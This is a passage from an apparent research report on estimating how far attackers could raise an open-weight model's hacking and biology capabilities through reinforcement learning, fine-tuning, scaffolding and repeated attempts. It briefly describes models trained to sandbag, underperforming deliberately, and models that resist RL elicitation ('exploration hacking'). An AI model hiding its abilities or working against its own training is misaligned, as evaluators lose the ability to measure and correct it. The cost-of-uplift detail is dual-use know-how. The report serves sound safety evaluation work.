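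To find the best q, imagine moving a little probability from one answer to another. Each answer's contribution to the goal is q(y) × [R(y) − β log(q(y)/p0(y))], and adding a little probability to it changes the goal at a rate of

R(y) − β log(q(y) / p0(y)) − β

At the optimum this rate must be the same for every answer. Otherwise, moving probability from an answer with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would improve the result. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for q gives

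q(y) = p0(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

If a success gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets 0, training multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). That factor is about 148 when β = 0.2 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

| Success rate before training | After training, β = 0.2 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 97% | almost 100% |
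| 1% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 69% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.015% | 2.2% |

With β = 0.2, a model that solves a task once in 100 attempts becomes one that usually solves it, but one that solves it once in a million attempts still fails almost every time. Li and Liu point out that this threshold can make a skill seem to appear suddenly, even though the model always had a small chance of success. An answer with zero probability stays at zero, but language models give almost any text some tiny probability. Li and Liu therefore ask what a model can produce within a realistic budget, which they call its *accessible support*.

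In practice, this limit may not hold. Khatri and colleagues used no drift penalty, and without one the formula sets no bound on the lift. Replacing the reference copy during training, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, also weakens the limit because the lifts from successive rounds multiply. After three rounds at β = 0.2, each trained to its optimum, the one-in-a-million success would have a probability of 77%.

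The harder limit is that RL can reinforce only the successes the model produces, and a one-in-a-million success might never occur, even in a run as long as R1-Zero's. The formula also treats each task separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so practice on one task can make success on another more or less likely. Experiments are needed to measure how much these effects matter.

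### Higher reliability, narrower coverage

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that RL mostly makes existing skills more reliable. It compared models of 7 to 32 billion weights before and after RL, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but as the number of attempts grew, the starting models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, the starting version of a 32-billion-weight model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

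A small example shows how the two curves can cross. Suppose a benchmark has ten problems and the starting model solves each in 5% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@100 is over 99%. RL then raises the success rate to 80% on six problems and lowers it to zero on the other four. Pass@1 rises to 48%, but pass@100 falls to 60%.

Yue and colleagues also followed one model during training. Its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 kept falling. More compute made this model more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt, but reduced the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts.

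A model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right number by bad reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. The starting model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems from a school-level set and, excluding one unclear case, to five of six from a harder competition set. The programming results showed the same pattern and don't depend on this check, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

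Yue and colleagues ran most of their detailed comparisons without a drift penalty. When they added a small one, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower. This is surprising, because the penalty should help preserve the model's original variety.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, a 2026 study of a model with 1.5 billion weights, offers similar evidence. RL corrected the model's most likely answer on 29 school-level problems. The starting model could already solve all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. It solved them in 23.5% of single attempts, so they were not very hard for it. Longer training also improved reasoning modestly, but most of the improvement came from putting answers in the right format.

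### Longer training and agents

ProRL (2025), which trained a small model for an unusually long time, is the usual counterexample. Khatri and colleagues say the model had 1.5 billion weights and trained for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, using 16,000 GPU-hours. It found solution strategies beyond the starting model's abilities. At the Princeton group's price for H100s, those GPU-hours would cost about $72,000, well within a seven-figure budget.

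ProRL's recipe included a drift penalty, resets of the model and measures to keep its answers varied. If a reset also replaces the reference copy, it has the multiplying effect described above. But ProRL's results still conflict with those of Yue and colleagues, who saw coverage shrink as training went on and shrink further when they added a penalty. The choice of tasks may explain more of this difference than the length of training does, because a model has more room to widen its coverage on puzzles it can hardly solve than on school mathematics.

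Tool use could also make a difference, because a model that acts in several steps can combine them in new ways. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), using a 7-billion-weight model that could search a small collection of texts. They varied the number of attempts, up to 64, and the number of searches per attempt, up to five. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up the director's nationality.

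After RL on 200 questions, the model solved 81 of 100 such two-step questions within 64 attempts, compared with 77 before. It gained five questions and lost one. With a single attempt, its success rate fell slightly, from 36.3% to 33.5%. The trained model did better only when it had many attempts, which is the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the model could do, but the numbers are small. If training had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five gained and one lost would still occur about 22% of the time. The model also gained five and lost one on questions that needed two independent searches. A split at least as uneven as the combined result, ten gained and two lost, would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This is better evidence, but it still comes from one trained model.

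It is also hard to show that the starting model could not solve the new questions. If it answers a question correctly in 2% of attempts, it still has a 27% chance of failing 64 times in a row. The researchers' own explanation is that RL shifted the model towards search plans and reasoning it already used some of the time. Neither the starting model nor the RL-trained version benefited from more than two searches, so RL did not teach the model to carry out longer searches.

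### Answering before the tokens run out

A model can also raise its score by working faster. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model may use, and an unfinished answer scores zero however good the reasoning was. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separated this effect from the others by comparing 20 publicly released RL models with the models from which their developers had started. All the starting models could already reason at length. Each model had eight attempts at every problem, in physics and mathematics, and Yang divided the change in first-attempt score into three parts:

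- *finishing*, which is answering before the tokens run out;
- *reliability*, which is being right more often among finished answers;
- *reach*, which is solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the reverse.

At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, where the starting models often ran out of tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Raising the limit closed most of that gap without any training. On the problems where RL had helped at 4,000 tokens, the starting models scored 44% and the trained ones 68%. When Yang gave the starting models 64,000 tokens, they scored 80%.

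In 16 of the 20 cases, the starting model already finished nearly all its physics answers within the limit its developers had used for RL. In those cases, the gain came mainly from reliability, which rose in all 16, by an average of 3.2 points.

Reach was small on all four problem sets, averaging 0.3 points in physics and never exceeding 2.1 points on any set. Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and confirmed just five. In most of the others, the starting model solved the problem when given more attempts.

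Yang's strict definition of reach excludes any problem on which the starting model ran out of tokens even once. This matters for ProRL v2, a later version of ProRL, because its starting model often hit the token limit used in training. If problems that the starting model never got right counted whether or not it ran out of tokens, ProRL v2's reach would be 6.7 points. It is unclear how many of those problems needed a new skill and how many only needed more tokens. Across the 20 models, the number of training steps was only weakly related to how many new problems a model could solve, which is evidence against the idea that longer training is enough.

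Yang also ran RL on an 8-billion-weight model with physics problems and tried giving it the physical set-up of problems it almost never solved. On new problems, the gain came from the model finishing its answers, and the extra information did not clearly improve on ordinary RL. Qu and colleagues had more success by supplying the opening of a solution, but they measured the gain on the same hard problems they used in training, not on new ones.

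Training a model to finish more tasks within a token limit matters to an evaluator only if attackers face the same limit. An attacker who runs an open-weight model can give it as many tokens as the hardware allows. In that case, RL saves compute at deployment but doesn't let the attacker compromise new targets. A tight limit can matter more in a live intrusion, where slow work may give defenders time to react.

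### How coverage can widen without new skills

Cheng and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results. They trained two open-weight models, with 12 and 14 billion weights, on 48,000 mathematics problems and then gave them up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. Usually, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the starting models rarely solved, the larger model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. On a set of programming problems, the larger model's coverage moved in opposite directions depending on whether it trained on mathematics alone or on programming tasks as well.

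Their explanation is that a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out, and that RL mostly changes how often it chooses each strategy. Suppose the starting model solves a puzzle once in 10,000 attempts because it seldom chooses the right strategy. Its pass@1024 on that puzzle is about 10%. If training on other problems makes the right strategy ten times as common, pass@1024 rises to 64%. The model is only using a strategy it already had more often, but it seems to have learned to solve a new problem. The same process narrows coverage when training favours strategies that don't work on some of the test problems.

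Cheng and colleagues looked for this shift in the larger model's solutions to 240 questions. With equal numbers of attempts, the average number of different approaches to a question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the starting model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of these approaches may be new, but an approach that the starting model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

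This account fits most of the evidence, including the small gains on search questions. It is harder to apply to Prakash and Buvanesh's path-finding puzzles. After training on puzzles with small networks, the model could solve puzzles with large networks that it had always failed before. The training may only have made a search method more reliable, but in practice the model had gained a new ability.

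The disagreement is partly about what counts as an unsolved problem. Yang calls a problem unsolved after eight failed attempts, Zhai and colleagues do so after 64, and Yue and colleagues allow up to 1,024. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would usually fail every attempt in the first two studies, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts.

None of these studies trained or tested a model on dangerous tasks. They used mathematics, programming, physics, puzzles and questions about encyclopaedia articles, with models much smaller than gpt-oss. Results in mathematics may favour the view that RL only adds reliability, because models see so much mathematics in pre-training that they can already solve many problems with enough attempts. Breaking into a network over many steps is probably closer to BoxNet, where the starting model seldom succeeded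 and RL widened coverage. But gpt-oss had already been through a lot of RL, which makes it more like the models in Yang's comparison, whose coverage grew little.

### Forecasting from the starting model

If RL mainly raises reliability, an evaluator can learn much of what a large training budget would achieve without spending it. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 security challenges at the first attempt and 45 within 256 attempts. More RL compute could then raise its first-attempt score to at most 45. Making 256 attempts at each challenge takes 25,600 rollouts, less than 0.5% of the number DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero.

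The studies suggest that such a forecast overestimates what an attacker can do in one attempt. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and with each one the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256. Even on BoxNet, the trained model's pass@1 was 9.9%, while the starting model reached 34.0% with 1,024 attempts.

The forecast can be too low for an attacker who can also make many attempts with the trained model. On BoxNet, such an attacker would solve 51.0% of the puzzles, about 50% more than the starting model's score predicts. If RL adds skills or spreads a rare strategy to new problems, evaluators can detect the difference only by training the model and then giving it many attempts.

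The evaluator also needs enough attempts to catch rare successes. With a penalty of β = 0.2, RL could lift a success rate of 0.67% to 50%. The starting model would need about 450 attempts at that lower rate to have a 95% chance of at least one success. With a weaker penalty, RL could lift even lower starting rates to 50%, so the evaluator would need more attempts.

Making many attempts is informative only if the verifier is reliable. A model that guesses blindly on a four-option question has a 99% chance of answering correctly at least once in 16 attempts. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of bad written answers, a model that knows nothing would pass 92% of the questions within 256 attempts. The forecast is therefore much more useful in security, where a program can confirm each success, than in biology or chemistry.

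## Supervised fine-tuning and scaffolding compared with reinforcement learning

Instead of using RL, an attacker can fine-tune the model on examples of good work, build better software around it, or let it try again. Wallace and colleagues tried these alternatives with gpt-oss on security tasks and gained little from any of them, while Wei and colleagues improved an older model by more than 40% for under $36. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups used different starting models, challenges of different difficulty, and different ways of counting attempts.

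### Where imitation falls short

For a task with many steps, such as using a terminal to find a bug in a program, an SFT example is a full record of commands, outputs and reasoning. People rarely write such records, so researchers usually collect them from another model and keep the successful attempts.

The examples then show what the other model did in situations created by its own earlier choices. The trained model chooses slightly differently and ends up in situations that no example covers. Suppose a task takes 40 steps, and at each step the trained model has a 2% chance of doing something the other model would not have done. Its chance of completing all 40 steps without straying is 0.98^40, or about 45%. Once it strays, it is likely to make more mistakes, because it has not been trained to recover.

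Keeping only successful attempts can make this worse. If a strong demonstrator never starts a command that runs past the time limit, its examples don't show what to do when that happens. In RL, the model learns from its own attempts, including those that go wrong.

Imitation also tends to keep a model close to the demonstrator's level. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned some password-locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model. The trained models did better than Llama 7B, probably because they could not fully imitate its mistakes. But they often stayed far below their level with the password, however many examples they had. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

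Fine-tuning on good examples does not always recover a model's hidden ability either. In one task, the model had to explain why a piece of code was wrong. The researchers had built up its hidden ability with a form of RL, and fine-tuning on reference explanations left it well short of that level. They think this is probably because RL works better than imitation on this task.

A verifier can help produce training examples that are better than the demonstrator's usual work. If a model solves a challenge once in six attempts, the verifier can pick out the successful attempt to use as an example. A model can even learn from its own successes this way. This is close to one round of RL, except that the model learns nothing from its failures, so SFT and RL are not sharply distinct when a verifier is available.

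### What scaffolding can add

Scaffolding can give a model search results, exact calculations and a record of what it has already tried, but not the judgement to use them, because the model still chooses each step.

A scaffold can ask the model for four possible next steps and then have it pick the best one. If 30% of the model's suggestions are good, at least one of the four will be good 76% of the time. If the model picks a good one in 60% of those cases, it takes a good step about 46% of the time instead of 30%. But if only 0.1% of its suggestions are good, the four will include a good one just 0.4% of the time, so the model can't take a good step more often than that, however well it chooses. The model also judges the suggestions with the same knowledge it used to produce them, so it may pick its usual mistake.

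Scaffolding helps most when it makes a model do something useful that it otherwise wouldn't, such as planning ahead, checking a result or writing commands in the right format. RL with tools can teach a model to do these things unprompted, because attempts that include them succeed more often. Prompting for them through a scaffold then adds little. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss with extensive RL, so scaffolding could improve it less than it would an older model.

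### The alternatives OpenAI tried

For SFT, OpenAI ran an internal model, a precursor to o3, on its high school and uncategorised security challenges. Wallace and colleagues then fine-tuned gpt-oss on the successful attempts, but saw no real improvement. They also had gpt-oss reword every message before training, to reduce the mismatch between the two models. This did not help either, perhaps because rewording changes the style of an example but not the decisions in it.

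The SFT examples also came from fewer challenges than the RL run used. The RL run included the collegiate set, which is closer in difficulty to the professional challenges in the final test.

The researchers then tried a scaffold like the one described above, in which gpt-oss suggested k possible tool calls at each step and chose one. This helped only slightly. Neither the scaffold nor SFT added more than four percentage points, and neither would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

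In biology, OpenAI tested consensus voting, where the model answers a multiple-choice question several times and its most common answer is used as the final one. This did not improve the score on the tacit knowledge test. Voting works when a model's mistakes vary between attempts. If the model had a 76% chance of answering each question correctly, a vote among many attempts would bring its score close to 100%. Voting would change nothing if the model always got the same 24% of questions wrong. OpenAI's result is closer to the second case, which suggests that the model was consistently wrong about some facts.

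These results do not show that RL is better in general. RL's gain on the professional challenges was within the margin of error, so no method clearly beat the others there. Wallace and colleagues say they investigated SFT and scaffolding only briefly, and they report no SFT run aimed at raising skill in biology. SFT might have helped more in biology. On ProtocolQA, for example, o3 scored about 11 points higher than the retrained gpt-oss, so o3's answers would have been obvious examples to train on.

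OpenAI's scaffolding test was also narrow. Gpt-oss often failed because it waited on slow commands or made formatting errors, and choosing among suggested next steps does not directly address either problem. Wallace and colleagues list their simple scaffolds as a limitation and cite earlier work in which models did better with software that tracked progress and passed parts of the task to other agents.

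### The estimate of 367 attempts

Wallace and colleagues also estimated how far gpt-oss could get by simply trying again. In an appendix, they fit this curve to its scores on the professional challenges:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the success rate for a single attempt, and α measures how much retries help. If α = 1, the attempts are independent. A smaller α means later attempts add less, because the model keeps failing in the same way or because the remaining challenges are harder. If p were 20%, for example, seven independent attempts would bring the score to 79%. If the same model needed 367 attempts to reach 75%, α would be about 0.31.

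OpenAI estimates that a score of 75% takes 367 attempts. The main text and the appendix both give this target, but a figure caption says it takes hundreds of attempts to reach "50% professional human level performance". In the formula, (1 − p)^(k^α) has to fall to 0.5 for a score of 50% and to 0.25 for a score of 75%. Since 0.25 is 0.5 squared, k^α must be twice as large for 75% as for 50%. If 75% takes 367 attempts, 50% takes about 184 when α = 1 and about 92 when α = 0.5, so the caption probably has the wrong target. The caption also refers to a human level, although the researchers had no human scores for these challenges.

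Even with the right target, the estimate can change considerably with the number of attempts. A challenge that the model solves on average once in 1,000 attempts will usually look impossible after 16, but the model has a 31% chance of solving it at least once in 367.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that common ways of fitting such curves predict poorly from a small number of attempts. One reason is that the pattern in the first few attempts can differ from the later pattern. OpenAI's formula differs from those they criticise, but it has the same problem. Kazdan and colleagues got better predictions by modelling how difficulty varies between problems and by using more of the attempts on the hard ones.

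Singh and Singh (2026) prove a more general limit in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. Suppose researchers make 16 attempts at each problem and count how many problems have no successes, one success, two successes and so on. Even with unlimited problems, these counts do not generally determine the score for more than 16 attempts. In four sets of mathematics and programming results, the counts left the failure rate at 1,000 attempts uncertain by a factor ranging from 1.5 to more than 2,600. OpenAI's main security scores also come from 16 attempts per challenge. If the curve uses the same data, the true number could be far from 367 in either direction.

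That many attempts would cost little. The Princeton budget of eight GPU-hours covered up to 33 attempts at each of 36 challenges. At that rate, 367 attempts at one challenge would cost about $11, or $110 if each attempt by gpt-oss took ten times as much computation. Wallace and colleagues think well-resourced attackers could afford so many attempts when working offline, for example searching open-source code for flaws. On a live system, the risk of being noticed would probably deter them.

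### Five methods on a budget of $36

Wei and colleagues worked with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model made for programming. Their main test was InterCode CTF, a set of challenges from a competition for high school students. They dropped ten faulty challenges, used 54 for practice and kept 36 for testing. They then tried five ways to improve the model's results:

- *Repetition:* the model tries the same challenge again from the start.
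- *Longer attempts:* the model gets more rounds of commands and replies.
- *Prompt rewriting:* after each failure, the model reads the failed attempt and writes itself advice on what to stop doing and what to try next.
- *Self-training:* the researchers fine-tune the model on its own successful attempts at the practice challenges.
- *Scaffold redesign:* the model proposes new versions of the software that controls its work, and the researchers test them on the practice challenges.

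The table gives the average number of test challenges that the model failed with each method.

| Method | Attempts per challenge | Failed, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, 20 rounds | 1 | 16.2 |
| Longer attempts, 30 rounds | 1 | 15.1 |
| Self-training, 5 passes | 1 | 16.8 |
| Self-training, 10 passes | 1 | 16.6 |
| Scaffold redesign, 2 iterations | 1 | 13.2 |
| Repetition | 10 | 7.0 |
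| Prompt rewriting | 10 | 6.7 |

Resampling the original model's runs gives a second estimate of 15.1 failures instead of 16.2, so differences of about one challenge mean little.

The gain of more than 40% is relative to a single attempt by the original model, which succeeds 58% of the time. Ten attempts with prompt rewriting solve about 81% of the challenges, an increase of 23 percentage points, or 40% of the starting score. But ten attempts without rewriting do almost as well, so most of the gain comes from repetition, and rewriting mainly makes the model reach a similar score a little faster.

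This explains much of the apparent conflict with OpenAI's results. OpenAI reported pass@12 for gpt-oss both before and after training, so its starting score already included the benefit of twelve attempts. Wei and colleagues counted that benefit as part of the improvement. That is reasonable for showing how much a single-attempt test can miss, but their 40% and OpenAI's four points aren't directly comparable because they measure different things.

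The challenges also differed in difficulty. Gpt-oss already did well on high school challenges, and OpenAI was trying to raise its score on professional ones. Longer attempts barely helped Wei and colleagues' model with problems that were too hard for it. On Cybench, which has 40 professional challenges, it solved an average of 2.0 with 10 rounds per attempt and 2.5 with 30.

### Targets that can and cannot be reset

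Repetition and prompt rewriting work only on non-stateful targets, which the attacker can reset or copy. For stateful targets, Wei and colleagues assume the attacker gets one attempt and count only that score, so most of the 40% disappears.

Scaffold redesign was the most effective of the remaining methods, reducing failures by about three out of 36 challenges. Much of the improvement came from eliminating formatting errors, which had caused 2.9 of the original failures. However, more attempts ran out of rounds, and further redesigns did not help. The model failed 13.4 challenges after nine iterations, compared with 13.2 after two. The researchers chose between designs by their scores on the practice challenges, and chance strongly affected those scores.

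The evidence for self-training is mixed. The model learned from 33 successful attempts, which the researchers split into 181 prompts and responses. They report that the version trained for five passes through this data consistently beat the original on the test challenges. But it did slightly worse in their count of failures, shown in the table. Ten passes raised the first-attempt score on the practice challenges but made the model's attempts less varied, so it gained less from repeated attempts. That version also got stuck repeating the same response about twice as often as the original.

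Self-training used most of the eight GPU-hours, so an attacker with this budget and a resettable target would do better to use the compute for more attempts. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators, at a minimum, keep increasing the number and length of attempts until the score stops rising. Otherwise, the attacker may have been able to achieve a later gain from training without training.

### Learning from 486 successful attempts

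*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for imitation in security. CTF-Dojo is a collection of 658 public security challenges that a model can work on in isolated practice environments. Two open-weight teacher models, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, solved 274 of them. The researchers kept at most two successful attempts per challenge so that easy ones would not dominate, which left 486 examples.

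They then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3 models on these examples and tested them on three other sets of challenges. The table gives first-attempt scores in percent.

| Model | High school | University | Professional | Average over all challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 65.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 83.5 | 10.4 | 17.5 | 31.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the stronger teacher | 82.5 | 6.2 | 27.5 | 30.3 |

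The trained model slightly outperformed its stronger teacher on average, partly because its training examples were better than the teachers' usual work. The researchers kept only successful attempts and gave the teachers published solutions as hints where they could find them. Hints raised Qwen3-Coder's success rate on the CTF-Dojo challenges from 23.9% to 32.5%. The researchers removed the hints from the examples before training.

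On the professional challenges, however, the student still scored ten points below its teacher, DeepSeek's model. There are only 40 of these challenges, so the student improved from about two solved to seven, while the teacher solved eleven.

The smaller versions, with 8 and 14 billion weights, each improved by 5.6 points on average, compared with 9.9 for the largest. Scores mostly kept rising as the researchers added examples, so using more than 486 might have raised them further. The quality of the examples also seems to matter. An earlier project used 9,464 synthetic attempts, about 19 times as many, and brought the same 32-billion-weight model to 33.4%, only 1.5 points higher than the 486 examples did.

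The most likely reason imitation helped Qwen3 but did so little for gpt-oss is that gpt-oss had already had extensive agentic training. Zhuo and colleagues say that open models perform poorly on these tasks because they lack training data for agentic work. Examples of complete attempts would supply some of that data. However, nobody has trained both models on the same examples to check this explanation. OpenAI does not report how many examples it used, so a smaller or less varied set could also account for the difference.

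Zhuo and colleagues showed that a modest set of good examples can substantially improve a security model. They did not try RL, which they name as a natural next step, so their results do not show whether RL on the same challenges would have done better.

### Recovering a hidden skill

Imitation is very efficient when a model already has a skill but doesn't show it. Greenblatt and colleagues found that one good demonstration was often enough to recover performance on tasks with long written answers. Training on one area of mathematics also recovered performance in the others, and training on either mathematics or programming helped with both. Multiple-choice questions on general knowledge took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries less information and is easier to memorise.

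Later work supports the result for single demonstrations. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of every model that researchers had trained to underperform deliberately.

RL was less dependable in the password experiments. In each of the main method's 50 rounds, the model answered 640 problems and the researchers fine-tuned it on 64 of the best answers. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated one so weak that it rarely produced a correct answer to reinforce. When the locked model produced only random text, RL recovered nothing.

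A hidden skill may also be harder to recover when nobody deliberately trained the model in it. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that their locked models had received special training in the hidden task, which probably made good answers easier to elicit. When they trained small models from the start to hide a skill, recovering it took two to four times as much data. Evaluators should therefore not assume that a single demonstration is enough for an ordinary model, and a failure with poor demonstrations is weak evidence about what the model can do.

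### Choosing a method

If the model has had little agentic training, an evaluator should try fine-tuning it on good examples before RL. The examples teach it the basic pattern of using tools, and each costs much less than the many failed attempts that RL may need before the first success. They should come from a demonstrator that is better than the model, or from attempts that a verifier has selected. As open-weight models improve, fewer better models remain to copy. Zhuo and colleagues avoided models from OpenAI and Anthropic because the companies' terms restrict using them to train other models. A criminal could ignore those terms, but the companies could still refuse the requests or close the account.

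For a model that has already had extensive RL, such as gpt-oss, general examples and simple scaffolds are likely to add less. More RL is then worth trying if the model sometimes succeeds at the training tasks and the evaluator has a reliable verifier. Even in security, a suitable verifier can take work to build. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes RL tasks in which the model has to trigger a specific known flaw in a program. A complex program can crash in dozens of ways, so the check has to distinguish the intended flaw from the others. It also has to use little compute, because it runs after every attempt.

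Without a verifier, an attacker can't easily use RL or pick out the one success among hundreds of attempts. Demonstrations are then more valuable, provided the expert writing them knows more than the model. They are especially valuable in biology and chemistry, where an expert can write a good answer faster than a laboratory can test one.

Repeated attempts and prompt rewriting are the best starting point for an attacker who has a few dozen dollars and a target that can be reset. Training becomes more attractive with a larger budget, especially if the attacker has many targets or only one chance at each.

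An attacker with enough money can also combine the methods. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes a small security model that was trained on examples before RL. Greenblatt and colleagues found that adding SFT on mediocre demonstrations often let RL reach high scores in fewer steps. The demonstrations give the model its first successes, and RL can then improve on the demonstrator. An evaluator who tests each method only on its own may therefore underestimate what an attacker could achieve by using them in sequence.

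## How the estimate can be too low or too high

An evaluator who trains a model until it scores 40% on a test has shown that the model can reach about 40%. Someone with better data or a better idea might reach 60%. The best score an evaluator finds is therefore a lower bound on what the model can reach, and treating it as an upper bound requires extra assumptions.

### From a lower bound to an upper bound

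The evaluator has measured the best score among the methods they tried, but wants to know the best score among the methods the attacker could carry out. A method here includes the data, the training recipe, the scaffolding and the number of attempts. If the evaluator has tried every method the attacker could carry out, the attacker can't do better than the evaluator. No evaluator can try every method an attacker might think of, so the case for an upper bound has to be indirect. This requires that the evaluator have more resources, more skill and a wider range of methods than the attacker, and that further effort has stopped raising the score.

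An evaluator with ten times the attacker's budget can still underestimate the model's dangerous capabilities by stopping training while the score is still climbing. A flat score is also weak evidence of the model's limit if the evaluator tried only one training recipe, because a different recipe can raise the level at which the score flattens.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on AI capabilities but not upper bounds. They also accept that evaluators can assess certain misuse risks with enough effort. These claims are compatible because a bound for one kind of attacker with a fixed budget may be defensible, even though nobody can bound what anyone might ever do with a model.

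The estimate can also be too low because the grader misses an improvement. In the theoretical preprint *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) argues that a test can measure only the distinctions its grader can draw. For example, if a grader can't tell a laboratory plan that works from one that merely reads well, a model's score won't rise when it learns to write plans that work. The evaluator may then conclude from the flat curve that training has stopped helping. The evaluator can solve this problem with a better grader but not with more training.

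Luck can make even the lower bound too high. Suppose an evaluator compares five trained versions of a model on 52 questions, and each version has a true success rate of 25%. If the chance errors in their scores are independent, the highest of the five scores will be about 32% on average. Testing that version again on new questions removes this error.

In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI describes the biology tests as designed to measure the model's "upper-bound capabilities", but says the capture-the-flag results are probably lower bounds, because better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially. Better elicitation could raise the biology scores too, so they support an upper bound only if OpenAI can argue that it tried harder than an attacker would.

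### Reasons the gpt-oss estimate may be too low

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fallen short of the model's maximum capability for several reasons. One is that their training data was small and uneven. They tried to cover biology and security broadly, but an attacker interested in one kind of target could devote a whole data budget to it.

OpenAI tested the models with simple tools, mainly a browser or a terminal. It suggests that specialist software, combinations of several models, or a judge model that picks the best of several answers (best-of-N) might have raised the scores. An outside reviewer recommended using best-of-N in all the evaluations. OpenAI declined because it had already tried similar scaffolding in some tests and expected little gain in the others. That was a reasonable guess for security, where the gain had been small, but OpenAI had less evidence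 for written biology answers.

OpenAI also declined to measure how well an open model could do the tasks that a closed model refuses. It argued that closed models rarely refuse its test questions, which are mostly harmless, so the result would be of little use for judging malicious tasks. This is a fair point about the tests, but the estimate still leaves out attackers who use more than one model.

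The estimate also leaves out any gain from restoring the hazardous text that OpenAI filtered out before pre-training, since the researchers did not test this.

Noise makes small gains hard to detect. Wallace and colleagues note that some of their confidence intervals are several points wide, especially in security. Suppose training raises a model's true success rate from 25% to 30%. An evaluator would need about 1,250 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, assuming that the model answers every question once before training and once after, and that the two sets of results are independent. The two protocol-debugging tests had 108 and 52 questions. Noise can raise a score as easily as lower it, but a gain too small to be statistically significant is only weak evidence that the model did not improve.

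The estimate assumes that the model does not work against its own training. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that researchers can make a model resist RL elicitation, though they could also detect such models and recover the hidden skill.

### The open models that OpenAI did not retrain

OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models in the comparison. The measured lead of gpt-oss over each of them is therefore too large by the amount the same training would have raised that model's score, which makes the estimate of marginal risk too high.

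On TroubleshootingBench, for example, the retrained gpt-oss led DeepSeek's R1-0528 by about 7.3 points, and the whole training process had raised gpt-oss's score by about 2.7 points. If R1-0528 had gained as much, the lead would have been about 4.6 points.

The study probably overstates the marginal risk of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues point out that most differences in the set-up favour gpt-oss, so they are more confident that a rival is truly more capable when it scores higher. For the same reason, a higher score for gpt-oss is weaker evidence that it is more capable than its rivals.

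OpenAI's incomplete elicitation of gpt-oss has the opposite effect, making its measured lead over the rival too small. If a more thorough attacker could add another u points to gpt-oss, the measured lead is still too large overall as long as the same effort would add more than u points to the rival. That is likely, since gpt-oss has already had part of its possible gain and the rival has had none, but it could be false if gpt-oss is unusually easy to improve. Wallace and colleagues list ease of fine-tuning and ease of running the model among the factors that their scores leave out. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, so an attacker needs little hardware to use it.

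### Reasons the estimate may be too high

An attacker with a million dollars may still lack an RL system as good as OpenAI's. OpenAI's own researchers also advised on which training settings would give the best performance. An outsider who spent the same amount would probably get a smaller gain in capability.

This advantage can't have inflated the gpt-oss biology scores by much, because an attacker who did no further RL for skill would lose only the gain from that RL. Browsing and biology data together raised scores on OpenAI's four tests by about 2 to 9 points over the version that no longer refused. The advantage would matter more in a study where RL produced a large gain.

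Inferring real-world capability from benchmark scores is a larger source of error. Wallace and colleagues say that a poor result on security benchmarks is a strong sign that a model lacks key skills, but a good result doesn't guarantee that it has High capability. In biology, even a high score doesn't show what a novice could do with the model's answers.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

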